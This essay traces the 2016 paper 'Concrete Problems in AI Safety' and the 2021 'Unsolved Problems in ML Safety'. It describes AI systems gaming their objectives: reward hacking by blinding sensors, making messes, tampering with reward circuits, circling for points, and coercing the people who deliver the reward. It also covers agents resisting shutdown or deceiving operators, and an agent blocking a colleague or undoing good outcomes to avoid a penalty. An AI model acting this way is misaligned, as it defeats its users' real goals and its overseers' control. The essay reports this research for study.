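# Concrete problem lists as a way into AI safety for machine learning researchers

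## Why machine learning researchers kept away from AI safety before 2016

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially unintended harm. Since 2016, several groups have tried to draw machine learning researchers into the field with concrete problem lists, which are papers that describe safety problems in standard machine learning terms and propose experiments researchers could start now. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the best known, and a broader list followed in 2021. The effect such a list could have depends on why researchers had stayed away before 2016. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how these systems learn and what the early warnings about them claimed.

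### How a machine learning system learns

In machine learning, programmers choose a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers instead of writing out the rules a system follows. They feed the model data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve a score. The formula for this score is called the objective function, and training maximises or minimises it. Dario Amodei, the first-named author of the 2016 paper, gives examples in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016). The objective is the share of words a speech recogniser gets right, the share of pictures an image classifier puts in the correct class, or the probability of winning for a program that plays the board game Go.

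Much of the field's commercial success had come from supervised learning, in which people label each example with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a system instead acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward from time to time, and learns by trial and error which behaviour collects the most reward. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy in the first half of 2016, used the example of a program by the company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games. The program chose controller inputs, and its reward was the game score.

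Both kinds of training can fail in mundane ways. Amodei told his interviewer, the risk researcher Seth Baum, that a speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers in quiet rooms does terribly on accented or noisy speech, because the data it receives in use differ from its training data. The objective can also be wrong. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats a textbook case in which the designer of a robot vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor but gives it the goal of picking up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again for ever.

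### What the warnings claimed

The warnings about AI that reached the public around 2014 concerned catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of a society or larger, and in particular existential risk, the subset that threatens humanity's survival or its future. The two people best known for these warnings came from outside machine learning. Nick Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

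*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) summarizes an earlier argument that highly intelligent AI could be dangerous. Humans dominate other species through intelligence, so a system far more intelligent than any human could come to control its surroundings as humans have. It could be dangerous without being malicious, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and goes unmet if someone switches the system off or rewrites it. By default, the system would therefore have an incentive to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist its operators.

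Soares and Fallenstein argue that even a goal that sounds harmless can be dangerous. In their example, a machine told to cure cancer kidnaps test subjects and covers the biosphere with laboratories, because the instruction left out everything the people who wrote it took for granted. Making the machine clever enough to work out what they meant would not help much, because it could understand their intention without sharing it, just as people know that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

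Karnofsky also explained why testing might not reveal the trouble. A sufficiently capable reinforcement learning system could find that the surest way to get a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that reports it, and then to avoid being shut down. It could do this only once it was quite sophisticated and knew a lot about the real world, so it might look safe in every earlier test. He called such failures "accident risks" and thought they could cause a global catastrophe, though he did not rate the overall likelihood as high and wrote that existing systems posed no such danger. He put the chance of what he called transformative AI, meaning AI that would bring about a change at least as large as the industrial revolution, at 10 per cent or more within twenty years.

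### The climate of opinion

The most quoted reply came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. He repeated the comparison on stage in San Francisco the next year (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, made similar remarks for years afterward. He called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists in a 2018 newspaper report, quoted in the blog post *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*.

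Official events had the same tone. Between 24 May and 7 July 2016, the White House co-hosted four public workshops on AI, two before the Amodei paper came out and two after. Conn watched all of them and noticed how often researchers insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues. They did not want to think about superintelligence. Yet when they described their own work, they brought up control, transparency and bias, which matter for advanced systems too.

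This evidence is only suggestive. Conn worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The organisers had also steered the programme towards the short term, since the title of the July workshop, as listed in Open Legal Blog Archive's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016), limited it to technologies "in the Near-Term". An earlier Future of Life Institute report on the first two events found that the insistence on the short term was strongest in the first, which dealt with law and governance. The White House's own conclusions were more favourable to long-term concerns than many of its speakers were. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes its recommendation to invest in research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed".

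Researchers may also have been less hostile in private. Karnofsky's team asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers to talk, deliberately seeking out sceptics, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of those 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question, and seemed broadly supportive once someone raised it. The sample probably overstates support, because a few prominent people who might have been hostile declined to talk, and anyone speaking to a prospective funder has a reason to be agreeable. Even so, the conversations suggest that much of the field had hardly thought about the question, rather than having considered and rejected it.

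### Disbelief, fear of alarm and the missing experiment

Researchers had at least three reasons for keeping away, and they often voiced them in the same breath.

Some researchers did not believe in the risk. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, an answer on the website Quora, Ng wrote that he saw no realistic path from present AI to a threat to humanity. He pointed out that nearly all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, which depends on a limited supply of labelled data. A panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened in 2008–09 had already reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves at a runaway pace, although its members favoured more research on unexpected behaviour in complex systems.

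Others feared the effects of discussing AI risk publicly. Ng thought that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom". Karnofsky took the risk seriously but shared part of the worry. He thought publicity had already produced crude media portrayals, which could bring on premature regulation. Researchers who opposed such regulation could then turn against any discussion of risk. Russell and colleagues complained that people had called their agenda "anti-AI". A researcher whose grants and reputation depended on the public's goodwill towards AI could reasonably stay silent, even with some private doubts.

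Many researchers also did not know how they would work on AI safety. In the full version of his Mars remark, Ng said the danger was so distant that "I don't know how to productively work on that". The shorter version he used on stage omits this point and sounds like plain disbelief. Talking to Baum, Amodei attributed much of Etzioni's doubt to the same vagueness about how anyone would work on the problem. Karnofsky noted that the culture and institutions of machine learning gave people little incentive to engage. This compounded the difficulty, since researchers could not publish experiments they did not know how to design.

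A concrete problem list directly addresses the last of these obstacles. It describes a failure, identifies where in the training process it arises, and proposes something to build and measure.

A list of concrete problems can partly ease the fear that discussing AI safety will cause alarm. Amodei and colleagues argued that accidents can be discussed without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them invites speculation. They added that even small accidents could make the public lose trust in automated systems, which gives researchers worried about a backlash a reason to work on safety. But authors can't control the headlines about their work, and a suspicious reader could still ask what had prompted their interest in safety.

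A list of experiments does not answer researchers who disbelieve in the risk, because it contains no forecast of when powerful AI will arrive and no argument that it would escape control. Russell and colleagues did argue against disbelief. They compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying if the chance of a fire is merely non-negligible, and recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. Ng could accept this reasoning and still say that the money would do more good spent on job losses. A problem list does not settle that dispute, but it lets someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy work on a safety problem for other reasons.

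### Two earlier agendas

Research agendas for AI safety existed before 2016. In 2015 an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, called for work to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". More than 8,000 people signed it, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Etzioni. The signatories' views varied so widely that a signature shows little about what any of them believed. The letter doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, and signing it only meant agreeing that the research was worth doing.

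The priorities document of Russell and colleagues, which accompanied the letter, asked for more. Its short-term half begins with labour markets, liability law and autonomous weapons before it reaches computer science, where it sets out four headings:

- verification, or proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?");
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not still behave badly ("Did I build the right system?");
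- security against deliberate manipulation;
- control, or keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running.

The long-term half applies the same headings to much more capable machines and openly discusses systems that take control of their own reward signals or resist being switched off.

A machine learning researcher could follow all this without difficulty and still finish it with no project to work on. In verification, for example, a theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", but for a learning system operating in the real world, φ may be false and ψ may be the wrong requirement. The guarantees that learning theory offered applied mostly to simplified settings and, as the document concedes, needed prohibitively large samples. The document points to neighbouring fields such as formal methods, control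 theory and law, and occasionally suggests experiments on simple systems, but it seldom specifies what to train, on what data, or how to tell whether a method has worked.

MIRI's agenda required a very different education from the one machine learning researchers had. It was released in December 2014 with six supporting papers, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Before anyone built a highly intelligent system, Soares and Fallenstein wanted a mathematical account of what it would mean for one to reason reliably.

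One of their problems concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself. The two must make the same move, so they either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. Standard causal reasoning wrongly recommends defection, because it treats the copy's move as fixed on the grounds that the program can't physically affect it. A sound method would have to work out what would happen if an algorithm returned an answer that it does not in fact return, and no satisfactory theory of that existed. Other problems in the agenda include how a system could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and what preferences would make a machine shut down when a button is pressed without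 giving it any reason to cause or prevent the press.

These are real questions, but little in a machine learning degree prepares anyone for them. MIRI's reading guide starts with set theory, computation, logic and probability. In the comments on the *MIRI research guide*, Nate Soares said that understanding the institute's active research did not require knowing modern AI. A commenter who was writing AI code in his spare time objected that the work was too far from practice and irrelevant to him. Soares answered that Claude Shannon had described in 1950 how an ideal program would play chess, long before any practical program could beat a champion and without needing the programming tricks of the day.

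The distance from mainstream research was partly deliberate. Soares and Fallenstein chose "uncrowded" problems, ones that ordinary AI research might not solve along the way, and they left out program verification mainly because an active community was already studying it. Choosing problems this way tends to exclude work that machine learning researchers already know how to do.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Reviewers had examined five of MIRI's papers and agreed, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy was not a wholly detached judge, since four of its technical advisers, as MIRI (2016) pointed out, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the obvious rival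 to MIRI's work for researchers' attention.

### Two disputed questions

When the Amodei paper appeared, many people in the field would sign a letter about AI safety, but few could name an experiment to run. The paper used accident framing, which presents AI safety as the prevention of accidents in real systems and does not rely on scenarios about superintelligence. People have argued about the effects of this framing ever since. One dispute is whether it made safety an acceptable subject for an academic career, or whether researchers would have come round anyway as their systems grew more powerful. The other is whether a field gradually stops working on catastrophic risk when a problem list brings in people who do not believe in the catastrophe. In this claimed effect, known as dilution, the field grows while the share of its work and concern directed at catastrophic risk shrinks.

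## How the 2016 paper restated the worry as five machine learning problems

Six machine learning researchers released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on 21 June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory about six months old. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI had described their worries in terms of superintelligent agents. *Concrete Problems* recast many of these worries as mistakes a programmer could make while training an office-cleaning robot. A decade later, *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) still calls the paper the "classic statement" of the modern AI safety problem.

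### Amodei's reasons for writing it

Amodei came to the subject from speech recognition, where he had seen accurate systems fail without warning. In the interview Conn published in August 2016, he said he had searched the machine learning literature for work on such failures and found a fair amount, but it was badly scattered. Papers on one kind of failure rarely drew on papers about another, many concerned a single application, and much of the work predated the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he believed machine learning researchers should, for now, stick to the kinds of system people had built. He saw a "middle space" between these two bodies of writing for general thinking about present systems and those likely to arrive within a few years.

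Amodei was blunter about both camps a year later in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said the people already working on AI safety discussed utility functions and incentives very abstractly, with many unstated assumptions and little that anyone could act on. He found machine learning researchers "a little bit confused" too. They largely thought that AI safety was about machines malevolently rising up against their creators, or they worried that anyone who discussed it would feed that fear. Amodei's answer was to use what he regarded as a standard research technique, finding a problem that can be tested today and is similar to the abstract or future one. Nobody could experiment on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human's, because nobody could build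 one.

He told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity, although he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the likely result. He also conceded that work on the five problems might turn out to be ordinary machine learning with no bearing on the systems people eventually build, and that powerful systems would almost certainly have some problems of their own. Both interviews took place after the paper was published and were with people who cared about long-term risk, so he had some reason to stress that side of his thinking.

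### Accidents, sorted by where training goes wrong

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine learning system when its designers specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process, or make some other machine learning error. The definition sets no minimum for the system's intelligence or the damage done, so it covers both a broken vase and the destruction of a city, provided the designers intended something else. Amodei told Wiblin that this was deliberate, because he wanted to classify failures by what goes wrong and not by how powerful the system is.

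The definition excludes deliberate harm. The paper lists misuse, security, privacy, fairness, transparency and economic policy as related subjects and leaves them to other researchers. Amodei later called transparency, the study of why a neural network does what it does, an important problem the paper had not discussed.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts accidents by where the process fails. The designer may have written the wrong objective function, so that the system does harm even with unlimited data and perfect learning. Negative side effects and reward hacking are problems of this kind. In other cases, the designer knows the right objective, or can at least recognise a good result on inspection, but checking takes too much time or money to do often. The system must then extrapolate from a few checks, which is the problem of scalable oversight. The objective may also be right but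 the learning may fail, because the data are too few or badly chosen or the model is too simple. This category includes safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift (a difference between the training data and the data met in use).

Researchers can use this sorting to see which component to repair, but the boundaries between groups are loose. Amodei used only two groups when he talked to Wiblin, and he placed oversight under wrong objectives because a system with too little feedback can end up with the wrong goal.

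The amount of earlier research also varied greatly among the five problems. Amodei and colleagues say that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature, and they spend much of those sections reviewing it. Side effects and reward hacking had much less, and oversight somewhat less, so the authors offer preliminary ideas for these three. They suggest that side effects and reward hacking had been neglected because researchers working with simple systems seldom met them. Side effects are far more likely in a complicated environment, and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward dangerously.

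The paper therefore restated the worry mainly in its first two problems. Robustness researchers could recognise the last two as their own field under a new heading. *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, acknowledged that many of the problems were not new.

### Negative side effects

A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, it implicitly gives the vase no value.

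Suppose completing the task earns 10 points and each step loses 1. The direct path takes 5 steps and breaks the vase, while a detour takes 7 steps and leaves it intact. The direct path scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the detour scores 10 − 7 = 3, so a robot that maximises its score breaks the vase, and better training makes it do so more reliably. A penalty of *p* points for breaking the vase lowers the direct path's score to 5 − *p*, so the detour scores higher once *p* exceeds 2.

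The penalty works because somebody thought of the vase in advance. An office also contains electrical sockets, walls and many other things a robot could damage, and no designer can list them all. The designer wants the robot to "move the box, subject to common-sense constraints". Amodei and colleagues connect the difficulty to an informal discussion of "low impact" agents by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They also relate it to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. That problem is how to describe an action to a reasoning program without listing everything the action leaves unchanged.

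Their first suggestion is to penalise change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's total reward at each step in this form:

*total reward* = *r* − β · *d*(*s*, *s′*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state of the world, *s′* is a state chosen for comparison, *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how heavily the difference counts. Penalizing changes instead of banning them lets the robot make those the task requires. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette will outweigh the penalty.

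The difficulty is in choosing *s′*. The obvious candidate is the state of the room when the robot started. Suppose the robot loses 3 points at the end of the task for each object no longer in its original condition. The robot now takes the detour around the vase and scores 3. Then a colleague walks over to close a window that was open at the start. If the robot lets her, it finishes with 3 − 3 = 0, but if it can keep the window open by taking two extra steps to block her way, it finishes with 3 − 2 = 1, so it blocks her. The penalty counts every change, whoever made it, so the robot has a reason to resist other people and even natural changes.

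Krakovna and colleagues produced this behaviour in a small simulated world. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it interferes with the dish. An agent with no side-effect penalty left the dish alone. A penalty based on the starting state caused agents to take the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it, because eating it would have been an irreversible change.

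Amodei and colleagues had foreseen the problem and proposed a better comparison, with the state that would have resulted if the robot had followed a passive policy, such as standing still. This separates the robot's effects from changes that would have happened without it. The colleague would have closed the window anyway, so the robot now receives no penalty for a closed window. Blocking her would take two steps and incur a penalty of 3.

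Measuring an agent's side effects against what would happen if it stayed passive is difficult, partly because passivity is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests starting instead from a policy known to be safe but mediocre and improving it. The measure also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan, for example, can count as one constant condition or as continual change.

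Krakovna and colleagues found a less obvious flaw. In another of their simulated worlds, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end unless the agent lifts it off. The agent earns a reward for lifting it. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

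"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposes penalising influence, so that a robot would avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. One existing measure of influence, empowerment, captures how much information an agent's possible actions can carry about its future situation. The paper explains why penalising empowerment would not work as it stands. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because it can only be pressed or not pressed. An agent gains far more empowerment if someone merely writes down everything it does. The penalty could even lead a robot to smash a vase to remove its own option of smashing it later.

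In the proposed experiment, a researcher builds a toy environment with a simple goal, such as moving a block, and scatters vases around it. The arrangement changes in every episode so that the agent can't memorise it. The researcher then checks whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being told to. If it does, the researcher moves to richer environments, and then tests whether the same penalty works on tasks the agent has never seen.

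### Reward hacking

If the cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it can disable its vision, cover a mess with something opaque, or hide when people are around so that they can't point out new ones. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes to clean. In each case, the robot can easily satisfy the objective as written while defeating its purpose.

It would be natural to blame the programmer and fix each bad objective as it turns up. Amodei and colleagues reply that the same causes keep producing bad objectives, which makes them a fit subject for research. They describe six causes:

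- **The robot sees only part of the world.** Its reward depends on what its camera shows, and the camera can be wrong or covered. In principle an equivalent reward based on observations always exists, but it is often far too complicated to use.
- **Complicated systems contain bugs.** The more strategies an agent has available, the more likely it is that one of them exploits an error in the reward.
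- **Some rewards depend on abstract concepts.** A neural network may have to judge whether the agent has met its goal, and certain inputs can fool such networks.
- **A good indicator stops being good under pressure.** A robot's use of bleach may track how much it cleans, until the designer rewards the use of bleach and the robot pours it down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law.
- **An objective can feed on itself.** If an advertising program shows popular advertisements in larger type, they attract more clicks and become more popular still.
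- **The reward exists somewhere physical.** A sensor or a circuit has to compute it, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with that part.

The paper grouped earlier work from very different fields under one heading, reward hacking. Researchers using evolutionary methods to design a circuit that kept time had instead got one that picked up radio signals from a nearby computer. Specialists in advertising systems had studied feedback loops. Theorists had written about "wireheading", in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal, but had done few experiments on it.

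Most of the remedies that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests for reward hacking have a known weakness. Capping the reward removes the incentive for extreme strategies but doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. Combining several rewards makes cheating harder, unless one trick works on all of them. A designer could also deliberately leave a loophole as a trip wire that stops the agent if it exploits the flaw, though a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere.

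"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment based on the "delusion box", a theoretical device that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in 2011. An agent with access to the box can alter its own perceptions so that it appears to be earning a high reward. Researchers could attach one to any existing reinforcement learning environment, but it would be more valuable to build environments where such opportunities arise naturally, such as a detailed physics simulation in which the agent can change the light that reaches its own camera. A successful method would pursue the real objective across many such environments.

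By 2017 Amodei had a simpler demonstration of reward hacking, which he described to Wiblin. His agent played a boat-racing video game that gave points only for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon full of targets without ever finishing the race. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue".

### Scalable oversight

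The cleaning robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a mobile phone. It could always be right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but nobody would buy it. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei gave his interviewer, Seth Baum, the subtler example of a concert ticket, which is valuable until the concert and rubbish afterwards. The robot has to learn such distinctions from a handful of questions.

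The full objective might be how happy the user would be after spending several hours inspecting the robot's work. Training needs far more judgements than a user could make this way, so the designer uses signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt. This brings back the two earlier problems, because such a sign may not count a broken vase against the robot and may reward it for closing its eyes to the mess.

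Amodei and colleagues turn the difficulty into a task called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, following an informal essay by one of them. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, but the researcher judges it on all of them. In the more interesting version, the agent chooses when to ask for the reward. An ordinary algorithm could ignore the episodes without a visible reward and learn very slowly from the rest. The aim is to use those episodes so well that the agent learns almost as fast as if it had seen every reward. It might discover, for instance, that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts a detailed evaluation, and later that visible dirt predicts that answer.

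The paper borrows from long-standing research in statistics and computer science on learning from partly labelled data. It also points to hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent sets broad goals and delegates the details to lower-level agents. The top-level agent then needs only occasional feedback, while the lower-level agents receive frequent rewards from those above them.

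A student could run the first experiment, which tests whether an agent that sees its reward in only a random 10 per cent of episodes can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart nearly as well as an agent that always sees it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes success as quite likely. The next experiments use Atari games, where the agent has to rely mostly on the score displayed on the screen. After that come robot movement or industrial control tasks, in which a person supplies the feedback directly.

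Scalable oversight is the clearest case of a problem that a researcher could take up for reasons unconnected with safety. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that progress on it would probably benefit reinforcement learning in general. Amodei, Christiano and others published a related method in 2017, in which a system learns its reward from people's choices between pairs of short video clips.

### Safe exploration

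To learn anything, an agent has to try actions whose results it does not know. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* compares two ways of learning about tigers, buying one and buying a book about them, and notes that very little prior knowledge is enough to tell which is safer.

Standard exploration methods don't distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones. Some occasionally choose an action at random, while others treat anything untried as promising. In an Atari game the worst outcome is a lost life, but a robot helicopter can crash. Engineers often guard against this with an override that makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers can foresee them, but they are much less useful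 for an agent that runs a power grid, where failures are harder to anticipate.

Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems and refer readers to two existing surveys. Earlier researchers had replaced the average reward with measures that give more weight to rare disasters. They had also trained agents on expert demonstrations or in simulators, and confined exploration to regions from which the agent could recover. A small drone high above the ground, for example, can experiment freely because there is time to rescue it. Few people had tried these ideas with deep neural networks, so researchers still had to find out whether they worked there.

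"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes an experiment using a shared set of toy environments with many kinds of pitfall. The dangers need enough of a pattern for a clever agent to predict them, and enough variety that it can't simply learn one trap. The hope was that researchers would use the set as a benchmark for comparing their methods, with the eventual goal of a single design that avoids catastrophe in all of the environments.

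### Robustness to distributional shift

A robot that learned to clean a factory floor may bring harsh chemicals into an office, or try to wash the office pet with soap. Machine learning systems are also often as confident in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones, so nobody is warned of the error.

Amodei's example was Google's photo-labelling system, which had tagged Black people as gorillas. He told Conn's interviewer that the training photographs had been mostly of white people, and that the system should have detected that its input was unfamiliar. Steinhardt's June 2015 essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, describes a program for picking out names in text that was 92 per cent accurate on one collection of documents but 58 per cent on another that looked much the same.

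In the paper's notation, the system trains on data from one distribution, *p*₀, and is then used on data from another, *p*\*. The designer has plenty of labelled examples from the first and few or none from the second. A good system should often perform well on *p*\* and detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help.

Statisticians already had a method for covariate shift, a favourable case in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not. The method weights each training example *x* by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), its probability in the new setting divided by its probability in training. Suppose that 95 per cent of a speech recogniser's training clips have an American accent and 5 per cent an Indian one, but its users divide equally between the two. Each Indian-accented clip then gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each American-accented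 one a weight of about 0.53. The resulting estimate of how well the system will do is unreliable because it depends heavily on a few clips. If the training data contained no Indian accents, no weighting could help. The method also assumes that the right answers stay the same, which cannot be tested without labelled data from the new setting, so it can fail without anyone noticing.

Amodei and colleagues also draw on econometrics, where researchers had developed ways to draw conclusions from models that specify only part of how the data arise. One line of work tries to estimate a system's error rate on new data without knowing the right answers. This can work even when accurate prediction is impossible, because it only requires finding that the error rate is high.

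"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes training a first-rate speech recogniser on a standard dataset and then testing it on noisy and accented speech. It need not transcribe this speech well, but it should be well calibrated, so that about 70 per cent of the words it gives a 70 per cent chance of being right are right. It must also do as well as before on ordinary speech. The paper points out that such a system would have obvious practical value.

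### Where superintelligence went

The introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions superintelligent systems but sets such extreme scenarios aside as unnecessary. It cites two academic critics of Bostrom's book, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, for the complaint that discussions of these scenarios lack precision. A survey of related work near the end of the paper returns to the subject and lists MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community". The paper contrasts MIRI's more philosophical approach with its own experiments on modern systems, and presents these experiments as useful against both short-term and long-term risks. It does not argue at any length that a remedy tested on a small agent would still work on a far more capable one.

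"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still includes some of the alarming material, in plainer language. Under reward hacking, it notes that when a person is part of the mechanism that delivers the reward, the agent gains an incentive to coerce or harm that person. This point is close to Karnofsky's scenario of the tampered reward sensor, but it takes up only one sentence in a list that also covers bleach and advertising.

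The emphasis had changed considerably in the year since Steinhardt's essay, which the paper names as one of its inspirations. Steinhardt asked whether AI deserves precautions beyond those of ordinary engineering, and his standard was whether it posed a risk that could affect a large fraction of the world's population. He wrote that a system that harmed only a few people would create a legal liability but might not justify a major effort. His list of dangers included cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and a powerful system pursuing too narrow a goal. Only the last clearly survives in the 2016 paper, as the problems of side effects and reward hacking.

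The joint paper reverses the priority by putting small-scale accidents first. Amodei and colleagues call them "a very concrete threat" worth preventing for its own sake, and say that the risk of larger ones is harder to gauge. But the case for urgency still rested largely on systems that did not yet exist. Olah (2016) described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing the paper on Google's research blog.

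## How the 2021 list widened the problems and left the catastrophic motive unstated

Five years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, two of its authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, worked on a second list with Nicholas Carlini of Google and Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes twelve problems, more than twice as many as the first list. Large language models had changed the field in the meantime, and the new list covers dangers that the first did not discuss. Hendrycks could connect all twelve problems to existential risk, but he and his coauthors deliberately kept the phrase out of the main text.

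### A definition centred on rare and distant harm

Hendrycks and colleagues define machine learning (ML) safety as research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare but extreme events, such as a stock market crash. Unlike the 2016 definition of an accident, this one gives priority to the worst outcomes and can include intentional harm. Hendrycks and colleagues chose problems that they expected to get worse as systems became more capable, or to become harder for other reasons during the 2020s.

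"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues for starting early without relying on superintelligence. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that engineers make about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. The internet's designers ignored security at that stage, and decades of patches have not made up for it. Methods from ordinary software don't carry over well to machine learning, because nobody writes the rules inside a trained network or can correct them with a few lines of code. Competition also pushes companies to compromise on safety. Boeing did so with its 737 MAX, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people.

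The 2016 list sorts problems by where training goes wrong, while the 2021 list sorts them by what a researcher can do about a hazard, which is how safety engineers tend to think. An appendix uses a wet floor as an example. A fan that dries the floor lowers the risk, and so does a warning sign that people heed. The risk is also lower for young adults than for the elderly, who are more easily hurt. In machine learning, robustness makes a system less vulnerable to hazards, monitoring reduces its exposure to them, alignment makes the system itself less hazardous, and systemic safety deals with hazards in its surroundings.

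### The twelve problems

Robustness includes surviving "black swans", extreme events outside a system's previous experience. Self-driving cars still had trouble with stop signs, because a sign may be tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a short preview of the paper, adds photographs of birds on the road and an ambulance in front of a green light. The paper calls for benchmarks extreme enough to challenge people too, including simulated worlds permanently changed by a sudden shock. It also calls for research on competent errors, in which a system skilfully does the wrong thing, such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight but chooses the wrong destination.

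Adversarial robustness means resisting inputs designed to fool the system. Most research had studied an attacker who can change an image only slightly. The attacker replaces an input *x* with *x* + δ, where the size of δ, measured by a *p*-norm, has to stay below a small limit ε. The limit gives researchers a common test, but real attackers don't keep to it. A malicious program doesn't have to look almost identical to a harmless one, as long as it gets past the detector. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore ask for defences against visible changes and against attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance.

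Monitoring research helps operators notice when something is wrong with a system. An anomaly detector should warn them of unfamiliar inputs and new kinds of misuse, with few enough false alarms that they keep paying attention. In 2021, detectors for large images could not reliably flag even random noise. Operators also need outputs they can trust, so a model should be well calibrated and assert only what it believes. Researchers can partly test honesty by checking whether a model contradicts itself, since such a model cannot have believed everything it asserted.

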